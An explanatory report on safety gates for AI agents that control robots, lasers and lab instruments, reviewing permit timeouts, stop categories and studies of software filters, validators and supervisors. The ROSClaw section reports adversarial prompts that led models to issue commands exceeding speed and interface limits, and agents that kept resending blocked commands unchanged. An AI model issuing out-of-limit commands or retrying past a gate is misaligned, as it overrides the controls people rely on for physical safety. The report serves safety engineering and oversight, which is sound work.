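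If a worker interrupts the light curtain during the move, the safety controller starts a stop. The stop may cut power at once (category 0), cut it after controlled braking (category 1), or leave the drives powered after controlled braking (category 2).

Removing power immediately has drawbacks. In a category 0 stop, every joint brakes as fast as it can and the arm may leave its programmed path, according to Universal Robots' *Glossary*. A category 1 stop keeps the arm on the path. Machines without strong brakes may also coast after losing power. Schneider Electric's *Definitions* warns people to stay out of the area until such a machine has come to rest.

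A controlled stop also has a weakness, because it depends on the drive to brake. In the drive that Schneider Electric describes, the controlled braking in a category 1 stop is not safety-relevant. ABB's IRC5 robot controller uses category 1 by default for its protective stops and removes power after about one second, according to the manual page *Protective stop and emergency stop*.

Suppose an engineer has a drive with the same one-second delay and cannot rely on its braking. The engineer would have to assume that the arm keeps moving for that second and then needs the cell's usual 0.2 s to stop. The safety distance becomes

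S = 1,600 × (1.0 + 0.2) = 1,920 mm

which is too far for loading trays by hand. A category 1 stop at this opening therefore needs either monitored braking or a much shorter delay.

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1 and must override all other functions in every mode, according to the standard quoted in JVL's *Emergency stop considerations*.

Many changes during a move do not endanger anyone, such as when the fixture turns out to be full, or when the gateway loses its connection to the permit program while the safety controller is working normally. In these cases, the gateway can request an ordinary controlled halt from the robot controller with the motors still powered, which resembles a category 2 stop. The gripper keeps its hold and the robot can resume easily. If the move is short, letting the arm finish and sending nothing further may be better. Because the halt request travels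 along the command path, the risk assessment cannot rely on it.

Afterwards, neither the agent nor the gateway should assume the move was completed. XAIR records the release of a command separately from its effect, and a command without feedback from the machine keeps the status "unknown effect".

### When an advisory permit is defensible

*Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026), a literature review, lists the choice between blocking, modifying, deferring and escalating an action among the field's open questions. The right choice for a particular action depends mainly on the harm that could result if the gateway proceeded without the permit.

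An advisory permit is reasonable if a certified safety function already protects people from the action and a mistake would be easy to correct. In the robot cell, sorting parts at the rear could qualify. The safety controller's restricted mode keeps the arm away from the opening, so the worker is not endangered if the gateway gets no answer. The gateway could send the move and log the missing answer, or choose a lower speed to limit damage to the parts. The lower speed would be an ordinary command, not a protective measure for people.

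Advisory permits also suit a trial period, because the engineers learn how often answers go missing before production depends on them. They should set an end date for the trial, because staff who see robots run normally without hundreds of answers will soon stop investigating the missing ones.

Waiting for a permit can sometimes do damage, as when a robot must lift a sample out of a furnace within seconds or the sample will be ruined. An advisory permit can be justified here if nobody can enter the area. But the plant should first consider whether the safety controller could remove the sample itself as a prepared response, since meeting a predictable deadline does not require an agent's judgement.

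The permit should be mandatory if the action is irreversible, if it could injure someone, or if the available hardware protection does not cover the hazard. In the last case, a mandatory permit is still not enough. For example, a laboratory laser without an interlocked enclosure needs the interlock, because a gateway that waits for an answer before it sends a command can't switch off the beam when someone walks in.

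Large research facilities have made a similar division. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) recommends treating an agent that controls instruments as "a fallible operator rather than as a safety controller". Requests outside the permitted range should fail before they reach the hardware, and the existing machine protection and operators' override should keep their authority. A dedicated gateway can let the agent read selected values by default and write only to the channels its task needs. Reading a temperature then needs no permit, so the plant can limit the wait, and the ten held requests a day, to actions that move or energize something.

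## What trials with AI agents and real equipment have shown

At Duke University, an AI agent writes and runs control programs for an experiment on trapped ions, which are charged atoms held in place by electric fields and cooled and controlled with lasers. A simulation, rather than a safety controller, must approve each program before it reaches the equipment, so the results apply only partly to the robot cell.

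### A software filter in front of an ion trap

Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *A hardware-safety-gated system for LLM-written native ARTIQ control code*, used an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. It writes Python programs for ARTIQ, the control system that times the laser pulses. A software filter handles each program in four steps:

1. A syntax check looks for forbidden constructs.
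2. A simulator on a separate computer runs the program without touching the equipment and lists every hardware operation.
3. The filter compares each frequency, amplitude, voltage and pulse with the limits that the operator has set for that device.
4. If everything is within the limits, the filter issues a single-use token for that exact request.

A person has to approve sensitive operations, such as switching off the field that holds the ions, and operations on instruments that the simulator does not cover. The team gave the agent no interface to the oven that supplies the atoms. If the filter cannot reach the simulator, it blocks the program and refers it to a person, as a gateway with a mandatory permit would.

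The filter protects the apparatus. It doesn't check whether the experiment makes sense, and it is no substitute for an interlock on a laser enclosure. It also leaves out some of what the hardware might do:

- **Earlier settings.** The filter checks only the outputs that the program itself commands, and takes no account of values left over from an earlier run.
- **Other branches.** The simulated photon counter always returns zero. If a program does one thing after a count of zero and another after a count of ten, the simulator runs only the branch for zero. The syntax check rejects such programs when it recognizes them.
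- **Unlisted devices.** The paper contradicts itself here. In the description of the filter, a device without configured limits causes a block, but the table of the filter's boundaries lists such devices as passing. Anyone who adopts the code should test this.

The filter also stores its approvals and skips the simulation if the agent resubmits an identical program, however much time has passed. This is more reasonable here than in the robot cell, where conditions change when a worker reaches through a light curtain, because the voltage limits stay fixed unless the operator changes them. But if the operator lowers a limit, old approvals still apply until they are deleted by hand.

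Within these limits, the agent built a five-stage calibration procedure and cooled the ions' shared motion almost to its lowest possible energy. It also designed a signal to cancel magnetic noise from the mains supply, which extended the time the ion kept its quantum state from 0.18 to about 1.5 milliseconds. The operator had to redirect the agent repeatedly during the noise work because it kept refining approaches that had stopped improving. These results come from a single campaign and measure scientific success.

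To test the filter, the team used a second apparatus at the University of Maryland, with live control hardware but no ions. The filter approved all 631 ordinary calibration scripts. At 95% confidence, this result is still compatible with a rate of false rejections of up to

ln 20 / 631 ≈ 0.5%

or about 47 a day for an agent that makes 10,000 requests. The ordinary scripts also fixed every operation in advance. An experiment that has to react to its own measurements could be perfectly legitimate and still fail the syntax check. A larger adversarial test, with 1,932 scripts in all, found that the filter enforced its configured limits as intended but left gaps outside that guarantee.

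### A camera monitor on two boards

In *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics…*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a system that itself orders a robot to stop if anyone comes too close. Two identical low-cost computer boards monitor the area around the robot through cameras. Each board runs a neural network that detects people, estimates their distance from the robot, and orders the stop.

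The language model works only at the design stage. It reads the text of ISO 13849-1 and drafts a rule, which engineers then have to verify:

distance ≥ maximum speed × signal delay + 1.5 × braking distance

Ordinary code applies this rule while the robot runs, so no language model decides whether to stop the arm.

The team measured the delay from the camera to the stop decision over 10,000 cycles in three scenes.

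| Scene | Average delay | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| One worker in clear view | 35.0 ms | 57.7 ms |
| One worker, partly hidden | 35.0 ms | 52.6 ms |
| Two or more workers | 39.5 ms | 53.9 ms |

These times exclude braking. A hand moving at 2 m/s travels 115 mm in the longest of them. That delay, which Huang and colleagues call the worst case, is only the longest that occurred in the test, and a rarer delay could be longer. The design partly allows for this because the software commands an emergency stop if a cycle exceeds its time limit.

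The team also caused faults on purpose and timed the response.

| Fault | Time to detect | Time to recover |
|---|---|---|
| Stalled neural processor | 2 ms | 0.3 s |
| Drop in supply voltage | 38 ms | 39.5 s |
| Lost heartbeat between the boards | 52 ms | 39.6 s |
| Sensor fault | 2,010 ms | 1.2 s |

A heartbeat is a regular message that shows a device is still running. To avoid reacting to brief disturbances, the boards wait 50 ms before treating a missing heartbeat as a fault, and 2 seconds before treating missing sensor data as one. A person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 3.2 m in those 2 seconds, so protection depends on the other board. The other board is also the only protection while a board restarts, which takes about 40 seconds. Huang and colleagues argue that this meets Category 3, under which no single fault may disable the safety function, but a second fault during the restart could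 still disable it.

The team reports delays for the stopping function but not how often the system fails to detect a person. A 58 ms response does not protect a crouching worker if the network mistakes them for a pallet. The second board may not help, because it is identical to the first and likely to make the same mistake.

Huang and colleagues reported accuracy for two planned additions to recognize unusual objects and dangerous behaviour. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the additions averaged 0.68 and 0.75, with a score of 0.45 on one set of test data. Both ran on a workstation and played no part in the stop.

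Nobody certified the system. Huang and colleagues describe it as a practical path toward Category 3 and PL d.

### An emergency stop on one chip

*An ISO 13849 compatible Emergency Stop System* (Wen and Tan, 2026), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden supported by Volvo Group, describes a system intended for autonomous vehicles in places such as mines and ports. It involves no AI agent, but it shows the kind of safety controller a gateway may connect to. The system has two safety channels on a single chip. The channels run on different types of processor, and each reads its own contacts in the emergency stop button.

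Every 5 ms, each channel sends the other a short message with its status, a sequence number and a checksum. If valid messages stop for 30 ms, or the two channels disagree for that long, the receiving channel declares a fault. Each channel also has a watchdog that restarts it after 50 ms without a signal. These times are design settings, and Wen and Tan give no measured time from pressing the button to stopping. The prototype had nothing to stop, since its outputs only lit indicator lamps. It also had no circuit to combine the two channels into one safe output.

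Wen and Tan tested the cross-checks between channels by disconnecting inputs by hand and injecting faults through software. The observing channel detected the fault in all four cases in each direction.

Wen and Tan estimated PL d themselves and report no certification. The weakest part of their estimate is protection against failures that disable both channels at once. They give the design 80 points on the ISO 13849-1 list for this protection, and Category 3 requires 65. But 25 of the 80 points are for protection against electromagnetic interference and similar influences, which they had planned for a later product and had not tested on the prototype. Without those points the prototype scores 55, so it does not yet meet the requirement.

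The status signals are easy to misread when deriving a permit from them. Each channel reports two values, "Out" for a stop request and "Good" for its own health.

| State | Out | Good |
|---|---|---|
| Starting up | 0 | 0 |
| Running normally | 0 | 1 |
| Emergency stop | 1 | 1 |
| Internal fault | 0 | 0 |

"Out" is 0 both in normal operation and after an internal fault. A gateway that read only this value would treat a broken safety channel as permission to move. The permit needs both values from each channel:

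permit = (Good = 1) AND (Out = 0)

### How often models propose forbidden actions

A gate's workload depends partly on which model sends the requests. *ROSClaw* (Cardenas, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) compared four models on the same robots. The ROSClaw system connects OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, to ROS 2, widely used robot software. Before a command goes out, a validator checks it against a list of permitted interfaces and a speed limit (1.0 m/s in the main test).

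The researchers wrote ten prompts that pushed the models to break the rules, such as "Go as fast as you can". Each model received every prompt ten times on a small wheeled robot, the TurtleBot3, and five times each on a four-legged robot and a humanoid. The table gives the share of prompts that led to at least one blocked command.

| Model | TurtleBot3 (100 prompts) | Four-legged Go2 (50 prompts) | Humanoid G1 (50 prompts) |
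|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 9% | 12% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14% | 16% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 31% | 34% | 38% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 43% | 48% | 54% |

The gap between GPT-5.2 and Claude could be due to chance. All four models date from early 2026 or before, and Cardenas and colleagues present the figures as an illustration of their method rather than a lasting ranking. The rates also come from prompts designed to cause trouble, so they cannot be used to predict how often an agent would exceed a limit during ordinary production. They do show that changing the model alone can multiply the number of bad requests a gate has to refuse.

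The validator blocked every out-of-policy command, but the researchers counted a command as out of policy only if the validator had blocked it, so this result was guaranteed. In these tests the validator enforced speed limits and permitted interfaces, and Cardenas and colleagues leave collision avoidance to other layers. A command to drive into a wall at 0.9 m/s would have passed without being counted as out of policy.

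Another test measured whether telling the model its limits leads to fewer blocked commands. With GPT-5.2 on the TurtleBot3, the share of prompts with a blocked command fell from 12% to 9% when the model was told its limits. In ROSA, a comparable framework from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, it fell from 22% to 14%. With 100 prompts per condition, either drop could be due to chance, but stating the limits takes almost no effort.

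ROSClaw gives the model a reason whenever it blocks a command, but in 19% of failed tasks the model kept resending blocked commands unchanged. This accounted for 31% of Llama 4's failures and 4% of Claude's. ROSClaw had no automatic limit on such loops, though its developers plan to add one. If a gateway already cuts off repeated unanswered permit requests, that cutoff could cover these loops too.

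### Practice at large research facilities

The Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray facility at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, uses AI agents on its equipment. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, published in September 2026, draws on that experience. It contains advice and working examples but no measured safety results.

For its accelerator, the facility uses Osprey, a platform for connecting agents to control systems where mistakes can have serious consequences. The accelerator has one control system with a few million channels, and every experiment depends on it. Staff therefore cannot confine an agent to a single instrument, as they can in a laboratory, so they restrict what it may write. The agents mostly just read data. In one case, an agent searched two years of records for failures in the beam position monitors and picked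 out the worst for repair.

When an agent is allowed to write to control channels, Osprey checks each command against a list of permitted channels and a limit for each one. The facility currently allows agents to write only for well-defined measurements. To measure the beam in the injector, for example, the agent chooses the configuration, and an existing routine moves the magnets through their settings. Osprey does not yet resolve conflicts between two agents that need the same part of the machine. The facility has managed without this feature so far because few agents can write.

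Another tool at the facility, BAIT MCP, handles requests for individual X-ray instruments. It sends every write through the single slot that also runs the measurement procedures. A scan in progress occupies the slot, so the control system refuses the write, although the agent can still read a motor's position. This interlock covers only commands that pass through the slot, so a person or another program can still move the same motor directly. BAIT MCP also acts on a write as soon as it receives one, without asking a person. The agent's own software has to include an approval step, and if a builder forgets to add it, nobody reviews the command.

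### Timeouts and heartbeats during long jobs

Some operations at the facility take hours. To free the agent for other work, its software can stop waiting after a set time and give the agent an interim message with a job number. The operation continues in the background, and the result arrives later. An agent that mistook the interim message for a failure might start the same scan twice.

A lost reply is more ambiguous, because the service that carries out the operation may have already accepted the request. The facility advises checking with that service before sending the request again. Likewise, software should not report a job as cancelled until the service confirms it. The arm may already be moving if a command goes unanswered, whereas if a permit query goes unanswered, the gateway has not yet sent the command.

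*PhyAgentOS* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) groups a task's actions into a session with a goal, starting conditions and limits. The agent writes the session but cannot send raw commands to the hardware. Before the session starts, a separate program called the WatchdogSupervisor checks that the chosen robot and software are compatible. It then monitors heartbeats while the job runs and passes on any timeout or cancellation. The robot's own speed and workspace limits apply whatever the supervisor does.

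Unlike a permit that the gateway checks once, this supervision continues after the first command and can end a session that has gone wrong. But the supervisor is ordinary software despite its name, and its heartbeat shows that a program is running, not that its data are current. The check before a session starts cannot replace the permit query, because a session may contain many moves and each hazardous one needs its own permit.

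Liu and colleagues also distinguish between a program finishing and its task succeeding. In their example, a gripper closes on empty air while every software layer reports success. A verifier therefore compares the evidence from the session with the session's goal and decides whether the agent should plan again.

### The laser-recovery figure

QuEra, which builds quantum computers from neutral atoms, is an early user of Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard. It let an agent control parts of a laser system. The lasers must stay locked to a very precise frequency to interact with the atoms. Anthropic reports that the agent developed a controller that recovers a lost lock 99.3% of the time without human intervention.

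Anthropic does not give the number of attempts, so the 99.3% figure is hard to interpret. One failure in 140 attempts and seven in 1,000 would both round to 99.3%, but the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would be nearly 4% in the smaller test and about 1.4% in the larger one.

The figure measures task success, not safety. A controller could recover the lock every time and still leave the beam on while someone had the enclosure open, and a failure to recover the lock might endanger no one. A safety figure would have to count events such as a command outside the permitted range or a beam staying on after an interlock opened. The success rate also describes the controller that the agent wrote, so it is weak evidence of how reliably an agent would operate the laser directly.

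### The missing evidence on permits and timeouts

None of these results shows whether a mandatory permit works better than an advisory one. The trapped-ion filter blocks a program when its simulator is unreachable, but Wang and colleagues did not compare this rule with a more lenient one. The ROSClaw tests varied the model and the prompt, but not the response to a missing answer. The camera monitor and the Chalmers prototype have timeouts inside the stopping system, where the rule of stopping when no signal arrives was already well established. None of the four studies measured what happens when a permit from a safety controller arrives late or gets lost.

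The conveyor tests by D'Agati and colleagues come closest. They showed that a fresh check of the machine's state catches outdated commands that an age limit alone lets through, which is good evidence for rechecking the state just before releasing a command. However, the tests dealt with wrong information and don't show what a gateway should do when it has no information.

The case for a safety controller that can stop the machine without the gateway does not depend on such trials, because it rests on accidents such as those with the Therac-25, on failure-rate calculations and on long industrial practice. Several conclusions about permits are still engineering argument:

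- **Blocking hazardous actions when no answer comes.** The argument is convincing wherever waiting is harmless, but nobody in these studies counted the accidents or damage that blocking prevents.
- **Allowing advisory permits for low-risk actions.** This assumes that the plant has classified its actions correctly and that staff will keep investigating missing answers. The second assumption is a prediction about people, and a laboratory test of software is unlikely to settle it.
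- **The time limits.** The 300 ms wait and 500 ms lifetime in the robot cell are examples. Each plant has to derive its own values from its network and its machine.

An experiment could test the first two points. A plant could run the same agent and robot with advisory permits on some days and mandatory ones on others, chosen at random, while keeping the certified stop in force throughout. The researchers would record damaged parts, lost production time, repeated requests and commands sent while the opening was occupied.

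They would have to discard some permit answers on purpose. Suppose the agent makes 10,000 requests a day, 0.1% go unanswered, and a worker is at the opening 5% of the time. If these events are independent, a missing answer coincides with a worker

10,000 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.5 times a day

and 60 such cases would take 120 days to collect. If the researchers discarded 2% of the answers, they would have 60 cases in about six days. Whether staff begin to ignore the warnings or bypass the gate would take much longer to find out.
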